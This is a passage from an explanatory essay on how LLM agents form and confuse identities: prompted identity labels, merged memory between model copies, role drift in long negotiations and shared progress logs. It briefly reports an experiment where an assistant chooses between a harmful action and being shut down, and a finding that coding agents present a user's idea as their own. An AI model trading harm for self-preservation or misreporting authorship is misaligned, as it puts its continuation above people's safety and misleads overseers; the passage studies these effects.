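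Even a temporary description of a model's identity can have a large effect on its behavior. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* reports an experiment from *The Artificial Self* in which an AI assistant must choose between a harmful action and being shut down. Changing how the prompt described the assistant's identity affected its choice about as much as changing its goal.

Labels for groups of agents work in a similar way. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents that were told each other's model families split along those lines, even though they shared a group objective. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), where a model saw its peers' answers before giving its own, a single sentence assigning it to a meaningless group influenced its answers more than a real difference in architecture did. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) found that agents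 behaved more alike when they saw one another's real model names than when they saw neutral names such as "Agent-A". An agent's idea of who is like it can evidently come from a few words in its prompt, regardless of the others' weights.

### Mixing up one's own memory with a copy's

When copies of a model exchange text, each copy can see where a message came from. Some newer systems instead let one copy read another's internal memory directly, which is faster but removes most signs of where the information came from. *Mine or Yours?* (Xu, 2026) tested whether a copy in such a system can tell which memories are its own.

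Two copies of a model each read a private card about choosing a delivery service. One card tells its reader, called Theta, to choose the most reliable service. The other tells Lambda to choose the fastest, and also mentions a $6 surcharge on Thursdays. Theta then gains access to the intermediate results that Lambda stored while reading. At each attention head, the part of the network that retrieves information from earlier text, the output becomes a mixture:

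o = o_own + β(o_partner − o_own), where β = wZ_partner/(Z_own + wZ_partner)

o_own and o_partner are what the head would retrieve from each memory alone, and the two Z values measure how strongly it attends to each. If the Z values are equal, β is one half when w = 1 and two thirds when w = 2.

With w = 1, Theta always gave the correct surcharge, which it could only have learned from Lambda. But when asked which priority it had originally received, it gave Lambda's in 49.3% of answers with Qwen3-4B and 49.1% with Llama-3.1-8B. Without the link, it never made this mistake. Xu had assigned each priority to each side equally often, so a copy that ignored which priority was its own would be wrong about half the time. With w = 2, the error rates rose to 95.8% and 85.1%.

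Including Lambda's name in the shared memory barely helped. The position of the memory mattered more. Lambda's memory originally occupied the same token positions as Theta's. When Xu moved it to the positions just before Theta's, the errors fell to 5.0% in Qwen but only to 43.4% in Llama. Even in Qwen, the copy hadn't learned who owned what. When asked for Lambda's priority, it answered correctly 12.8% of the time, down from 17.3% before the move.

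The copies couldn't detect the problem either. With w = 2, Qwen reported that someone had inserted another participant's memory in 96.1% of answers. It gave the same report in 93.9% of answers when the inserted memory was a duplicate of its own.

This evidence comes from two small models and one kind of artificial task, and the models' training presumably never required them to keep two merged memories apart. The stored results record where the model read each token, but not which copy read it. Merging the memories is like connecting robot 12's joint sensors to robot 7's controller with no signal that the sensors have changed. We would expect robot 7 to make mistakes, but those mistakes wouldn't show that robots can't learn about their own bodies.

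### Confusion through ordinary messages

Copies are much better at remembering which priority they were given when they communicate by text, at least in short exchanges. When Lambda sent a signed message, neither model in Xu's experiment ever claimed Lambda's priority as the one it had received. With an unsigned message, Qwen did so in 14.6% of answers and Llama in none. But when asked which priority they were using now, the models that received the unsigned message named Lambda's in 43% and 42% of answers. An agent can therefore adopt another copy's aim while correctly remembering that its own instructions were different.

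Longer conversations can make agents lose track of their roles. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had agents negotiate as customers and sellers in more than 2,500 conversations. Sometimes an agent booking a hotel room began to talk like the hotel. This kind of role confusion occurred in 5 to 70% of completed conversations, depending on the model and the setting, and usually after at least seven turns. Extra reasoning effort didn't help, but requiring structured replies reduced the rate to 9%. Many of the pairs ran on different models, so the confusion doesn't depend on the agents being copies.

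Agents can also lose track of where an idea came from. *XYEval* (2026) found that coding agents sometimes took a user's mistaken suggestion and later presented it as their own hypothesis.

None of these experiments covers the common case in which many copies work on one project for hours and write to the same progress log. A note that reads "I've fixed the date parser" looks the same whichever copy wrote it. The self-index won't help if the harness presents the whole log as a single file, because the entries have no separate roles. Recognising one's own style won't help either, since all the copies write alike, and a model that recognised its style perfectly would claim every entry. The harness can solve the problem by labelling each entry with the number of the instance that wrote it, as long as it also supplies each instance with its own number.
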